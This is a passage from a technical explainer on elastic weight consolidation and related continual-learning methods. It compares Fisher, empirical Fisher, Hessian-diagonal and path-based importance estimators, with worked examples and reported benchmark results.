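Near a minimum, the Fisher diagonal can stand in for the Hessian diagonal only if the network fits the labels or at least predicts their frequencies, or if the architecture makes the diagonal of the remainder zero anyway. *Affect and Effect* (2026), a paper on recognising emotions from electrical recordings of the brain, warns that the Fisher matrix can be a poor proxy for the expected Hessian when the data are noisy and the model cannot represent the true relationship.

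The second property makes the method practical. Written out for a classifier with N training inputs, the importance is

F_i = (1/N) Σ_n Σ_k p_k(x_n) (∂ log p_k(x_n) / ∂θ_i)²

Backpropagation, which training already uses to compute gradients, gives every derivative in this formula. One run computes the derivatives for all the parameters, for one input and one label. Summing over every possible label takes one run per label, but sampling labels gives an estimate with fewer runs. The formula doesn't use the correct labels, so unlabelled inputs from task A are enough.

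The third property holds because each importance is a sum of probabilities times squares, and so cannot be negative. The Hessian's diagonal entries can be negative away from a minimum, as in the tanh example, where the second derivative was −0.31.

With a negative importance, the spring's pull, λF_iδ_i, would change sign and push the parameter away from its old value, harder the further it moved. If λF_i = −2, the learning rate is 0.1, and task B's loss is flat in this parameter, each step multiplies the displacement by 1.2, so a displacement of 0.01 grows to about 91 in fifty steps. The penalty would also have no lower limit, so training would never settle unless B's loss eventually rose faster than the penalty fell. In the Bayesian derivation, a negative importance would require a Gaussian with negative variance, which is impossible.

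The Gauss-Newton matrix G may be a better choice than H even when H is available. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* gives two arguments for this, both labelled as speculation and both about optimisation. The first is that contributions from different examples to G cannot cancel, because none of them is negative, so a small sample of the data gives a more reliable estimate of G than of H. The second is that the curvature in R depends on errors and on second derivatives whose signs may change often as the parameters move, while the curvature in G is never negative. The second argument is also relevant to forgetting, since a penalty has to remain useful at some distance from θ_A.

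### Change in the output, right or wrong

The Fisher matrix has another interpretation that does not mention the loss. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the network's probabilities are p_k before a change in the parameters and q_k after it, the divergence is

KL = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k)

It is zero if the predictions are the same and positive otherwise. Averaged over task A's inputs and expanded to second order in the change δ, it becomes

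KL ≈ ½ Σ_i Σ_j F_ij δ_i δ_j

Swapping the two distributions changes only the terms of third order and above. This expansion is also the starting point for the natural gradient, an optimisation method related to Newton's.

A small example shows how accurate the formula is. Suppose a network with a single score θ predicts label 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ is set so that this probability is 0.9. The Fisher entry is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Raising θ by 0.5 raises the probability to 0.937. The true divergence between the old and new predictions is 0.0099, and the formula gives ½ × 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.0113.

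This expansion has no first-order term, because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when δ = 0. Dropping the first-order term from the Taylor expansion of A's loss, by contrast, required assuming that training had converged. The Fisher penalty is therefore a valid measure of change in the predictions at any parameters, including those of a half-trained network. It still ignores the higher-order terms, and a diagonal penalty also ignores the interactions between parameters.

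The penalty therefore protects the network's behaviour on task A's inputs, including its mistakes. If the correct label in the example is 0, the network is badly wrong, but the Fisher entry is still 0.09, and a correction is penalised as strongly as damage would be. The difference between preserving the network's answers and preserving its accuracy is small if it performs well on task A, but can be large if it was poorly trained.

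Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the same interpretation to test the Fisher matrix on a trained Atari agent. They added noise to the weights only in directions where the matrix is zero, which should leave the network's output unchanged. This was one of the noise experiments that led them to suspect that the matrix underestimates the importance of some parameters.

### The empirical Fisher and its critics

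The empirical Fisher uses the labels in the data, whereas the Fisher uses labels drawn from the model. The empirical Fisher therefore needs no sampling and takes only one backpropagation pass per example. Kunstner and colleagues note that other programmers have re-implemented EWC with the empirical Fisher, and that some papers call the empirical Fisher simply "the Fisher".

The empirical Fisher uses the labels in the data, whereas a sampling estimate of the Fisher information F would use labels drawn from the model's predicted distribution. Kunstner and colleagues point out that the empirical Fisher is therefore not an estimate of F from data, despite its name. How close the two matrices are depends on how well the model's probabilities match the process that produced the data.

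One defence of the empirical Fisher is that it is itself a generalized Gauss-Newton matrix, which is technically true. The usual version, G, keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the raw outputs and treats those outputs as linear in the parameters. The empirical Fisher results from dividing the computation later, at the predicted probability of the correct label, and keeping only the curvature of the final logarithm.

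Kunstner and colleagues reply that dividing the model from the loss later, at the probability p, also removes the reason for trusting the Gauss-Newton matrix G as an approximation to the Hessian. With the usual division, the remainder that G leaves out vanishes when the errors do. With the later division, the remainder is weighted by the slope of −log p, which is never zero. Under squared error, the Gauss-Newton entry for one example is s², where s is the slope of the prediction with respect to the parameter, and the empirical Fisher entry is s² times the squared error. As the fit improves, the Hessian approaches s² while the empirical Fisher approaches zero.

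Defenders also argue that the empirical Fisher and the Fisher agree once the model fits the data. Kunstner and colleagues accept this only if some setting of the parameters reproduces the true label probabilities and there is enough data to find it. Both matrices then approach the Hessian at the minimum. In their experiments with logistic regression, the empirical Fisher was a good approximation when the model's assumptions about the data held, and a bad one when they did not, even at the minimum and with plenty of data. Accuracy did not indicate whether the approximation was good, because the models with wrong assumptions classified at least 85% of examples correctly and the model with the right ones only 73%.

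A deep network is flexible enough to meet the first condition but tends to fail the second, because it can fit its training labels almost perfectly. Kunstner and colleagues argue that the individual gradients are then close to zero, and so is the empirical Fisher, but the Hessian generally is not.

We can test the claim that the two matrices agree when the model fits using the one-score model from the KL example, which is logistic regression with a single input, x = 1, and a single weight. The score is linear in the weight, so the remainder is zero and the Fisher entry, p(1 − p), is exactly the second derivative of the loss. For an example with label 1, the empirical Fisher entry is (1 − p)².

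| Data | Probability of label 1 | Fisher (and Hessian) | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example, label 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| One example, label 1 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 100 examples, 90 with label 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In the last row, the model predicts the frequency of the labels, and the empirical Fisher equals the true Fisher exactly. This depends on the ten examples with label 0, which supply nine tenths of the empirical Fisher. In the first two rows, the model fits the label itself, and the agreement gets worse as the fit improves. The true Fisher is 9 times the empirical one at p = 0.9 and 99 times at p = 0.99. The absolute difference shrinks only because both values go to zero.

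So "fits the data" covers two opposite situations. The empirical Fisher can be accurate when labels are uncertain and the network cannot memorise them. On the brain recordings in *Affect and Effect*, it came close to the true Fisher from about 500 samples onwards. The usual image benchmarks have nearly unambiguous labels, which networks learn almost perfectly, so the second row of the table describes them better.

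### Importances that fade as a model grows confident

The table also shows a problem with the true Fisher. Between p = 0.9 and p = 0.99 it falls by a factor of nine, while the empirical Fisher falls by a factor of a hundred. As p approaches 1, the Fisher shrinks in proportion to 1 − p and the empirical Fisher in proportion to (1 − p)². Kunstner and colleagues contrast a vanishing empirical Fisher with a Hessian that stays large. This contrast holds fully for squared error but only partly for cross-entropy, where the Hessian also shrinks.

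The low values are correct as second derivatives, since the loss of a confident network is nearly flat around θ_A, but they are a poor guide to the effect of larger changes. At p = 0.99, the weight in the example is about 4.6. If training on task B moves it to 0, the predicted probability falls to 0.5 and the loss rises by 0.68. The penalty term for this change is only 0.10 with the true Fisher and 0.001 with the empirical Fisher.

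The importances shrink by different factors, so raising λ does not correct the imbalance between them. A task the network has learned to 99% confidence gets about a ninth of the protection of one it has learned to 90%, or a hundredth with the empirical Fisher. Training longer on a task can therefore leave it less protected. The same imbalance arises between examples within a single task.

The Fisher entry can be small because the model is confident. Since the entry is a variance of sensitivities, it is also small when several labels are likely but their scores all respond to the parameter in the same way. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) uses this to explain why many language model parameters have small Fisher values on text the models generate themselves. A parameter that raises the scores of all the plausible next words by similar amounts barely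 changes their probabilities, so its low importance is justified.

Several papers from 2026 measure the fading or try to correct it. Wiest computed how much each example contributed to the empirical Fisher. In both classification and regression, the contribution at the 95th percentile was more than a thousand times that at the 5th, so a small part of the data determined most of the parameter importances.

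Those influential examples may be mislabelled. Wiest trained a small network on 512 points in two classes after flipping 5% of the labels. The squared output errors on the mislabelled points were about 81 times as large as on the others, and the mislabelled points contributed 78% of the sum of the empirical Fisher's diagonal. An EWC penalty built from this diagonal would mostly preserve the network's response to bad data. The true Fisher does not have this fault because its calculation doesn't use the training labels.

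Liu and Chang (2026) propose a simple repair for classifiers in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*. Their version of EWC uses the correct labels, so what they call the Fisher matrix is the empirical one. In the last layer, the importance of a weight leading to class k is the average of (p_k − y_k)² times the squared input to that weight. When a prediction is confident and correct, p_k − y_k is near zero for every class, so the example adds almost nothing to any of these importances.

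The repair is to flip the sign of every score while computing the importances. The probability for a confidently recognised class then drops to almost zero, and its gradient becomes large. In the one-weight example, the importance becomes p², which grows with confidence, from 0.81 at p = 0.9 to 0.98 at p = 0.99. But it no longer approximates the second derivative of the loss. The method gives high importance to parameters behind confident correct answers because they seem worth keeping, regardless of the local curvature.

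Liu and Chang report large gains from using reversed scores in EWC. On a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photographs, a network learned 50 classes first and then ten groups of five. Its final accuracy was 5.76% with ordinary EWC and 58.94% with reversed scores. When they divided the classes equally into twenty tasks, accuracy rose less, from 5.28% to 17.17%. In a sequence of four tasks combining images and text, reversed scores cut the share of the second task's learning lost by the end from 90.66% to 27.48%, and barely changed how well the model learned each new task.

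Some of this gain may come from the size of the importances rather than their pattern, because larger importances at the same λ strengthen the penalty. Wiest's comparison, which reports each method at its best-performing settings, is less favourable. On ImageNet-R, reversing the scores gave 56.9% accuracy, against 59.8% for ordinary EWC. The two tied on TRACE, a sequence of language tasks. On an image-segmentation benchmark, where a network labels every pixel, reversal improved the score from 0.09 to 0.31.

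Wiest's own correction divides each example's contribution by the squared size of its output error. For squared error with a single output, this recovers the Gauss-Newton matrix exactly, because the empirical Fisher multiplies each example's Gauss-Newton term by that squared size. With cross-entropy, it gives every example in the one-weight model an importance of 1, however confident the prediction. In the test with flipped labels, the mislabelled points' share of the diagonal fell from 78% to 5.4%, close to their share of the data. The segmentation score rose to 0.47.

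This correction gives a modest gain on ImageNet-R, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.93 to 3.07 percentage points over ten class orders. On TRACE the corrected and ordinary versions performed about equally well, so unequal weighting of examples cannot be the main limit on EWC in every setting. The correction also needs a small constant in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This constant makes the importance fade again for errors much smaller than the typical one, and the importance is still zero for an example the network fits exactly.

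*Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) addresses the imbalance between tasks by rescaling each task's Fisher diagonal to have the same mean as the first task's, so that a task's influence no longer depends on the raw size of its Fisher values. It uses the first task's mean because the simpler choice, setting every mean to 1, would have changed the effective strength of the penalty by several orders of magnitude in that experiment. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of parameters within a task, so it cannot restore importance to the parameters that well-learned examples depend on.

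## Computing the diagonal, and what shortcuts cost

Kirkpatrick and colleagues released no official code for EWC and did not explain in detail how they computed the Fisher diagonal. Programmers have since implemented it in several ways, and van de Ven notes that papers using EWC rarely specify which one they used. The choice affects the computing time and the size of the importance values, and may affect how much the network forgets.

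### Five estimators of the Fisher diagonal

The Fisher diagonal averages over task A's inputs and over the labels that the model might assign to each input. The estimators differ in how they compute these two averages. Task A has N inputs and K possible labels. For a single parameter, let g_n,k be the slope of the log-probability of label k on input n, and let y be the correct label.

| Estimator | Importance of the parameter | Backward passes | Bias |
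|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | (1/N) Σ_n Σ_k p_k(x_n) g_n,k² | N × K | None |
| Exact on a subset | The same, over m random inputs | m × K | None |
| Sampled label | (1/N) Σ_n g_n,c², with c drawn from the model's probabilities | N | None |
| True label (empirical Fisher) | (1/N) Σ_n g_n,y² | N | Uses the data's labels, not the model's |
| Squared batch gradient | Average over batches of ((1/b) Σ_n g_n,y)², with b inputs per batch | N / b | As above, and about b times too small |

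The exact method needs a backward pass for every label on every input. For 10,000 inputs, that means 20,000 passes with two labels and ten million with a thousand. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible tokens at every position, so the exact method is rarely practical there. Wiest instead samples one token from the model at each answer position.

Computing the exact sum over labels for only a random subset of inputs saves time. Van de Ven knew of only one study that had done this for EWC. Another shortcut is to sample one label per input, which avoids summing over all the labels. This estimate is unbiased because it draws each label with the probability that the exact formula uses as a weight.

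Using the true label takes the same compute as using a sampled one, but it gives the empirical Fisher, which can differ greatly from the Fisher when the network fits its labels closely.

### Squaring before or after summing

All the estimators except the last need a separate gradient for each example, because they square the gradients before averaging them. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, normally returns only the combined gradient of a batch. The simple way to get separate gradients is to process one example at a time, which is slow. Many EWC programs, including those in the continual-learning libraries Avalanche and PyCIL, square the combined gradient instead. Van de Ven thinks this is probably the most common version.

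Suppose a batch contains two examples, with slopes of +1 and −1 in some parameter. The average of the squares is 1. If we add the slopes before squaring, they cancel and the result is 0. The parameter then looks unimportant, although changing it affects the prediction on both examples.

Averaging over many random batches repairs part of the damage. Let half of a large dataset have a slope of +1 and half a slope of −1, and draw the examples in pairs. Half of the pairs have matching signs and give a squared mean of 1, while the other half give 0, so the average is ½. In general, if the slopes have mean m and variance v, the two calculations give

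average of the squares = m² + v

average squared batch mean = m² + v/b

When training has converged, m is zero and the batch estimate is 1/b of the empirical Fisher for every parameter. The relative importances are therefore unchanged, and multiplying λ by b restores the strength of the penalty.

The batch estimate is less reliable if training stopped early. With a mean gradient of m = 0.1, a per-example variance of v = 1 and batches of 128, the batch estimate is 0.018, compared with 0.008 if the mean gradient were zero. The parameter's estimated importance more than doubles only because training on task A had not finished moving it. The empirical Fisher barely changes, rising from 1 to 1.01.

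Labels sampled from the model avoid this problem because the slopes then average to zero for every input. Li and colleagues cite a proof that the squared batch gradient, corrected for batch size, is then an unbiased estimate of the Fisher matrix. A program can therefore keep the speed of batches by sampling labels, though this adds some noise.

Sampled labels also allow a penalty that needs no stored importances. Yin, Sun and Wu (2025), in *Unbiased Online Curvature Approximation for Regularized Graph Continual Learning*, re-estimate the penalty on each batch of the new task, using the current parameters. For a single training example, the full Fisher penalty is the square of Σ_i g_i δ_i, so computing it accounts for interactions between parameters without requiring the full matrix. They report that their method clearly outperformed EWC and similar methods on three graph datasets. But it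 measures curvature on the new task's inputs, whereas EWC uses the old task's.

### Van de Ven's comparison

Van de Ven tested all five estimators on Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10, each with five tasks and a separate output layer per task. The MNIST network was the 478,410-parameter one from the first section, and the CIFAR network was a reduced version of ResNet-18, a standard image network. Each task had 2,000 training steps, and each experiment ran with 30 random seeds. The accuracies below are for the best λ found for each estimator, and the times are for the whole training run.

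| Estimator | Split MNIST accuracy | Time (s) | Split CIFAR-10 accuracy (± standard error) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12% | 121 | 84.91% (± 0.65) | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 98.93% | 58 | 84.57% (± 0.72) | 668 |
| Sampled label | 99.12% | 101 | 83.77% (± 0.72) | 817 |
| True label | 99.12% | 100 | 83.28% (± 0.77) | 817 |
| Squared batch gradient, 128 per batch | 99.11% | 58 | 83.38% (± 0.66) | 667 |
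| No protection | 85.41% | 53 | 69.53% (± 1.34) | 627 |

On Split MNIST, the best scores barely differ, but the best λ does. The batch version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version. The formula above predicts a factor of 128 from the batches alone, and true labels shrink the importances further when the network is confident. (Van de Ven's printed formula adds up the slopes in each batch instead of averaging them. That would make the importances larger and the best λ smaller, so the result fits averaging better.)

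On Split CIFAR-10, both exact versions did better than the other estimators, and van de Ven concludes that exact computation is substantially better. The evidence for this is only moderate, because the exact version beats the true-label version by 1.63 points, with a standard error of about 1 point if the runs are independent. All five estimators improve on unprotected training by about 14 or 15 points, so the choice among them matters much less than using one at all.

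This holds only if the experimenter tunes λ separately for each estimator. Someone who takes λ from a paper that used exact values and uses it in a program that squares batch gradients may get a penalty a hundred times too weak. Van de Ven therefore advises researchers to report how they computed the Fisher diagonal and to reuse another paper's λ only if the implementations match.

Van de Ven also recommends using fewer examples to save time, while keeping the sum over labels exact. On Split CIFAR-10, the exact calculation added 345 seconds to the unprotected run. Using 500 examples added 41 seconds and lowered accuracy by 0.34 points, well within the noise. This scored slightly higher than sampling one label for every training example, which added 190 seconds.

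The noise in sampled labels may explain why so few examples are enough. Take the earlier one-weight model with a probability of 0.99 for label 1, where the Fisher entry is 0.0099. A sampled label gives a squared slope of 0.0001 in 99% of draws and 0.98 in the other 1%, so nearly the whole estimate comes from one draw in a hundred. At a probability of 0.9999, ten thousand examples produce one such draw on average, and there is a 37% chance that they produce none. The exact sum includes the unlikely label for every example, weighted by its probability.

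### Reusing the optimiser's squared gradients

Adam already keeps a running average of squared batch gradients, which it uses to set the step size for each parameter. After every batch, it updates this average, v, by

v ← β₂ v + (1 − β₂) ḡ²

where ḡ is the parameter's mean slope over the batch. Li and colleagues asked whether v could serve as the importance, since it is free once training ends. In their experiments, computing the Fisher diagonals took 332 seconds in total on Split MNIST, 1,246 seconds on Split CIFAR-100 and more than four hours on permuted MNIST. Loading Adam's values took less than a second. It also needs no training data, although developers seldom publish the optimiser's stored values along with a model.

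Adam's running average of squared gradients has the same weaknesses as the squared batch gradient with true labels. It also includes gradients from earlier in training, before the parameters reached θ_A. With the usual β₂ of 0.999, the last thousand steps make up about 63% of the average.

Li and colleagues put these values into EWC and compared them with the ordinary Fisher diagonal. With the task known at test time, the accuracies were:

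| Benchmark | Fisher diagonal | Adam's values | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 99.59% | 98.59% | 95.93% |
| Permuted MNIST | 94.55% | 94.47% | 78.17% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 75.96% | 75.30% | 61.82% |

The paper's text describes Adam's values as slightly better for EWC, but here they are slightly worse on all three benchmarks, though they keep most of the benefit. The results are more mixed when the network is not given the task's identity. When the tasks share one set of labels, Adam's values did better on Split MNIST (69.87% against 65.75%) and worse on permuted MNIST (92.32% against 94.61%). The worst case was permuted MNIST with a separate set of labels for every permutation and a single output layer, where accuracy was 29.64% with Adam's values, 48.25% with the Fisher diagonal and 46.73% without protection.

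The scale of Adam's values also matters. Li and colleagues got the best results by multiplying them by the number of examples in the dataset. They have no formal justification for this factor and suggest it as a starting point for a search. When they kept the λ tuned for the Fisher diagonal and did not rescale Adam's values, accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 fell to 61.53%, so the protection had no benefit.

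Old gradients seem to do little harm. Lowering β₂ to 0.95, which shortens the averaging window to about 20 steps, reduced accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 from 75.30% to 72.80%. Averaging over too few batches was apparently a bigger problem than including gradients from slightly outdated parameters.

Pruning tests how importance values rank the parameters, independent of the values' scale, because multiplying every value by the same positive number does not change which weights are removed. Li and colleagues removed 75% of the weights of an image network trained on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 64.8% when they chose the weights by the Fisher diagonal, 63.9% by Adam's values, and 58.8% at random. Adam's ranking was therefore nearly as useful as the Fisher ranking, at least for that network.

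### Probing the Hessian with random vectors

The Fisher diagonal can differ from the Hessian diagonal in networks with curved activation functions such as tanh, or before training has converged. Other methods estimate the Hessian diagonal directly by multiplying the Hessian by a vector z, which doesn't require building the matrix. The product Hz is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along z. Automatic differentiation, the technique behind backpropagation, computes Hz with a small multiple of the computation needed for a gradient.

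Choosing a z with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere gives column i of the Hessian, which includes H_ii. Getting the whole diagonal this way takes one product per parameter, or 478,410 products for van de Ven's MNIST network. Random probing needs far fewer. It sets every entry of z to +1 or −1 at random, computes Hz, and multiplies the two vectors entry by entry:

z_i (Hz)_i = H_ii + Σ_{j≠i} H_ij z_i z_j

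The diagonal entry appears unscaled because z_i² is always 1. Each product z_i z_j with i ≠ j is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the off-diagonal terms average to zero over many probes. *SANIA* (2023) gives a short proof that the estimate's expected value is exactly the diagonal. The method is usually named after Hutchinson, and *A Tight Analysis of Hutchinson's Diagonal Estimator* (2022) describes it as the most widely used diagonal estimator. The method's only setting is the number of probes.

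The tilted bowl from the first section, whose Hessian has 50.5 on the diagonal and 49.5 off it, shows how noisy one probe can be. If both entries of z have the same sign, the estimate is 100 for each parameter. If they have opposite signs, it is 1. These estimates average to the correct value, 50.5. For the untilted bowl, whose off-diagonal entries are zero, every probe gives the exact diagonal.

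*Stochastic diagonal estimation* (2022) writes out the error in the same way, as a sum over the off-diagonal entries in the parameter's row. With m probes, its standard deviation is

√(Σ_{j≠i} H_ij² / m)

In the tilted bowl, reducing the estimation error to a tenth of the diagonal entry takes about 96 probes. The method is least accurate for parameters that interact strongly with others. An estimate can also be negative when the true entry is positive, and a negative importance would push the parameter away from its old value.

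Probes drawn from a normal distribution also work, but z_i² then varies as well, which adds noise. *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)* (2025) prefers +1 and −1 for this reason. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) points out that the same procedure works for the Gauss-Newton matrix, whose products with vectors can be computed just as efficiently. For the usual losses, probing that matrix gives another unbiased estimate of the Fisher diagonal, without drawing any labels.

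### Passing second derivatives backwards

A cheaper approach, which Becker and Le Cun proposed in the late 1980s, sends second derivatives back through the network alongside the gradient. Elsayed and Mahmood (2022), in *HesScale*, revived and improved it. Let a_i be the weighted sum that enters unit i, and c_i the second derivative of the loss with respect to a_i. For one example, the weight from unit j to unit i has the Hessian entry

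H_ii for that weight = c_i h_j²

where h_j is the output of unit j. This step is exact. The method then needs c_i for every unit, and calculates it from the units k in the next layer:

c_i ≈ σ′(a_i)² Σ_k w_ki² c_k + σ″(a_i) Σ_k w_ki (∂L/∂a_k)

Here w_ki is the weight from unit i to unit k, and σ′ and σ″ are the first and second derivatives of the activation function. The exact formula also includes interactions between every pair of units in the next layer, which would make the amount of computation grow with the square of the layer's width. HesScale leaves them out. It starts from the exact values at the output, which are p_k(1 − p_k) for softmax with cross-entropy. Becker and Le Cun approximated that layer too, and Elsayed and Mahmood found that using the exact values instead made the results much more accurate.

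Leaving out the interactions can still produce large errors. Suppose a network gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and an active ReLU unit feeds both scores with weights of 1 and −1. The true curvature for that unit is 0.36, but HesScale gives 0.18. If both weights are 1, the unit raises the two scores equally and has no effect on the probabilities, so the true curvature is 0, but HesScale still gives 0.18.

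In *Revisiting Scalable Hessian Diagonal Approximations for Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Elsayed, Farrahi and colleagues measured the approximation error on MNIST images with a network of three hidden layers of 32 tanh units each. They computed the exact Hessian diagonal for each of 1,000 examples, summed the absolute errors over all parameters, and repeated this for 40 random starting points. They report each method's error as a multiple of HesScale's. HesScale had the lowest error, ahead of squared gradients, the exact Gauss-Newton diagonal and random probing. Even with 50 probes, random probing was poor, and worse than the methods that approximate the Gauss-Newton diagonal. Elsayed and Mahmood had found the same order on random data with a smaller network.

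This comparison probably makes HesScale look better than it is for estimating importances. It measures the error on one example at a time, while an importance is an average over a dataset. If each example gets a new random probe, averaging reduces the noise from the probes, but it may not reduce the error from omitted interactions.

Elsayed and colleagues also checked how much of the matrix HesScale ignores. They trained a network with four hidden layers of 128 units on images of handwritten characters. For each layer, they took the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the units' inputs and divided the size of its diagonal by the size of the whole matrix (size here is the square root of the sum of squared entries). A ratio of 1 means no interactions, and a random matrix with the same dimensions has a ratio of 0.09.

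| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Trained network | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

They conclude that the matrices are dominated by their diagonals both before and after training. This overstates the diagonal's dominance in the second layer, where a value of 0.54 means that the diagonal holds only 29% of the sum of squared entries. EWC computes its importances after training, when three of the four layers fit HesScale's assumption less well than before it.

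Elsayed and colleagues timed complete training steps while increasing the number of outputs and layers. On average, a step with HesScale took twice as long as one with Adam, and a step with a single random probe took three times as long. Dropping the σ″ term from HesScale gives a version that approximates the Gauss-Newton diagonal, takes 1.25 times as long as Adam and never produces a negative value.

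Elsayed and Mahmood suggest that better diagonals could improve methods for reducing forgetting, but their experiments test HesScale as a way to speed up training. For EWC on a plain ReLU classifier, HesScale would be no more accurate than the exact Fisher sum, which already equals the Hessian diagonal there. It would be faster when there are many labels, because it needs one backward pass per example, while the exact sum needs one per label.

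## Importance measured from the training path or from output sensitivity

The methods in the previous section all estimate a second derivative or a Fisher entry. Two methods from 2017 define importance differently. Synaptic Intelligence (SI) measures how much each parameter contributed to the fall in the loss during training, while Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) measures how sensitive the network's output is to each parameter. Both use the same kind of quadratic penalty as EWC, and both importance measures are closely related to the Fisher diagonal.

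### Credit for the fall in the loss

If a training step changes the parameters by small amounts Δθ_i, the loss changes by about Σ_i g_i Δθ_i. Zenke and colleagues add these products up over the whole of training on a task, which splits the total fall in the loss into one contribution per parameter:

ω_i = −Σ_t g_i(t) Δθ_i(t)

They then divide each contribution by the square of the parameter's total change, Δ_i, from the start of the task to the end:

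Ω_i = ω_i / (Δ_i² + ξ)

The small constant ξ prevents division by zero. The penalty is c Σ_i Ω_i (θ_i − θ_A,i)², without a factor of one half, and c sets its strength. Because SI keeps a running sum, it needs no extra pass through the data at the end of a task. Zenke and Laborieux note that SI uses the whole training path, whereas the Fisher matrix describes the loss only around the final parameters.

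A single parameter shows what the ratio measures. Let the loss be ½hθ², start at θ = d, and follow the exact gradient in tiny steps to the minimum at 0. The gradient is hθ, so the parameter's contribution is the whole fall in the loss:

ω = ∫₀ᵈ hθ dθ = ½hd²

The total change is d. With ξ = 0, the importance is therefore ½h, half the curvature. That is the right value for a penalty without a factor of one half. At c = 1, the penalty for a change δ is ½hδ², exactly the rise in the old loss. (Zenke and colleagues omit the half in their formula for a diagonal Hessian, although it follows from their more general one.)

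Larger steps inflate the ratio, which becomes h/(2 − ηh) with a learning rate of η. When h = 10, the ratio is 5.3 at η = 0.01 and 10 at η = 0.1, where a single step reaches the minimum.

When parameters interact, the result also depends on where training starts. Zenke and colleagues show that on any quadratic loss, ω_i averaged over random starting points is proportional to H_ii, but a real run has only one starting point. In the tilted bowl from the first section, where both diagonal entries are 50.5, a run starting at (1, 0) moves the first parameter from 1 to 0 and gives it an importance of 13.1, about half the correct 25.25. The second parameter moves from 0 to about −0.47 and back. It contributes 12.1 to the fall in the loss, but its net change is zero, so with ξ = 0.001 its importance is about 12,000.

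Zenke and colleagues also say that the normalised importances match the Hessian diagonal when the loss curves in only one direction, which they consider the interesting case for sequential learning. The two match only if every parameter has the same divisor. For the loss ½(3θ₁ + θ₂)², the diagonal entries are 9 and 1. Gradient descent moves θ₁ three times as far as θ₂, and θ₁ contributes nine times as much to the fall in the loss. Dividing each contribution by the square of that parameter's change gives both parameters an importance of 5.

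In a deep network the Hessian changes along the path, so Zenke and colleagues expect no exact relation to the curvature at the end, but they found that SI's importances correlate with measures taken there. The division may have little effect in practice. On permuted MNIST, where ξ was 0.1, the squared changes were so small that the denominator was almost equal to ξ for most parameters, which made their importance nearly ω_i times a constant.

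From the second task on, a contribution can be negative. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* explains that in its version of SI, this usually happens because g comes from the new task's loss alone, while the parameter change also reflects the penalty. The implementation sets negative estimates to zero so that a new task cannot weaken the protection of earlier ones.

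### Sensitivity of the output

SI has a particular problem with pretrained networks. A parameter may be essential to the task but hardly move during training, and SI then gives it too little credit. Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, make this criticism and propose to look at the trained network's output instead:

Ω_i = (1/N) Σ_n |∂‖f(x_n)‖² / ∂θ_i|

Here f(x_n) is the list of outputs for input n, and ‖f(x_n)‖² is the sum of their squares. A more direct measure takes the slope of each output separately, but needs one backward pass per output. In two short task sequences, the direct version lost 0.51 percentage points of accuracy on the first task and the squared version lost 0.50, so using the squared version seems harmless.

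The formula needs no labels, so the importances can be computed from whatever inputs the network receives in use. Aljundi and colleagues trained a network on eight recognition tasks, beginning with flowers, and computed the importances from images of only one flower species. Forgetting was 2% on that species and 8% on the whole flower dataset. Accuracy on the last task was 84%, compared with 69% when they protected everything. Only versions of EWC that use the empirical Fisher need labels, although Aljundi and colleagues list EWC as unable to use unlabelled data.

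MAS can understate a parameter's effect on the output because it uses the gradient of the squared norm. With a single output z, that gradient is 2z times the slope of z, so an input whose output is zero adds nothing to the importance, however sensitive that output is. Similarly, if a network gives two labels a probability of 0.5 each, the sum of squares is at its minimum and the MAS importance is zero, while the Fisher entry for the score is at its largest.

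### How gradient noise links the path to the Fisher

Frederik Benzing compared the three methods in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (2020), published in 2022 as *Unifying Importance Based Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*. Benzing notes that the sum for ω_i in SI should use the slope g over the full training set, but computing that at every step would take too long. Programs instead use the slope on the current batch, g + σ, where σ is noise that averages to zero. The same batch also determines the parameter change, so the noise enters the product twice.

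With plain gradient descent, the change is −η(g + σ) and the program records η(g + σ)². This averages η(g² + s²), where s² is the variance of the noise, instead of the correct ηg². If g is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the recorded contribution averages ten times the correct value. Zenke and colleagues knew that noise inflates the estimates and recommended a smaller c to compensate. Benzing found that the inflation also changes what SI measures.

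Most SI experiments use Adam, which divides each update by √v, where v is the running average of squared batch gradients. If noise dominates, each step then adds an amount proportional to

(g + σ)² / √v

Doubling all of a parameter's gradients quadruples the numerator and doubles the denominator, so the sum doubles. This suggests that ω_i is proportional to √v at the end of training. Since v approximates the empirical Fisher diagonal up to a constant, SI approximates the square root of that diagonal. This link to the Fisher depends on the noise being much larger than the gradient and on the sum over training steps behaving like the decaying average in v. The square root comes from Adam's division by √v. With plain gradient descent, SI adds up squared gradients without a root.

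Benzing built two variants of SI to isolate the bias. One removes the bias by taking the slope from a second, independent batch. The other keeps only the bias by multiplying the parameter change by the difference between the two batches' slopes, which is pure noise. Summed over all parameters, the bias was five to six times as large as the unbiased part.

Benzing then tested these variants and several related measures on ten permuted MNIST tasks and on the six-task mixed Split CIFAR benchmark, tuning the penalty strength separately for each. The standard errors were 0.1 to 0.3 points.

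| Importance | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR |
|---|---|---|
| SI | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| SI, unbiased | 96.3% | 72.5% |
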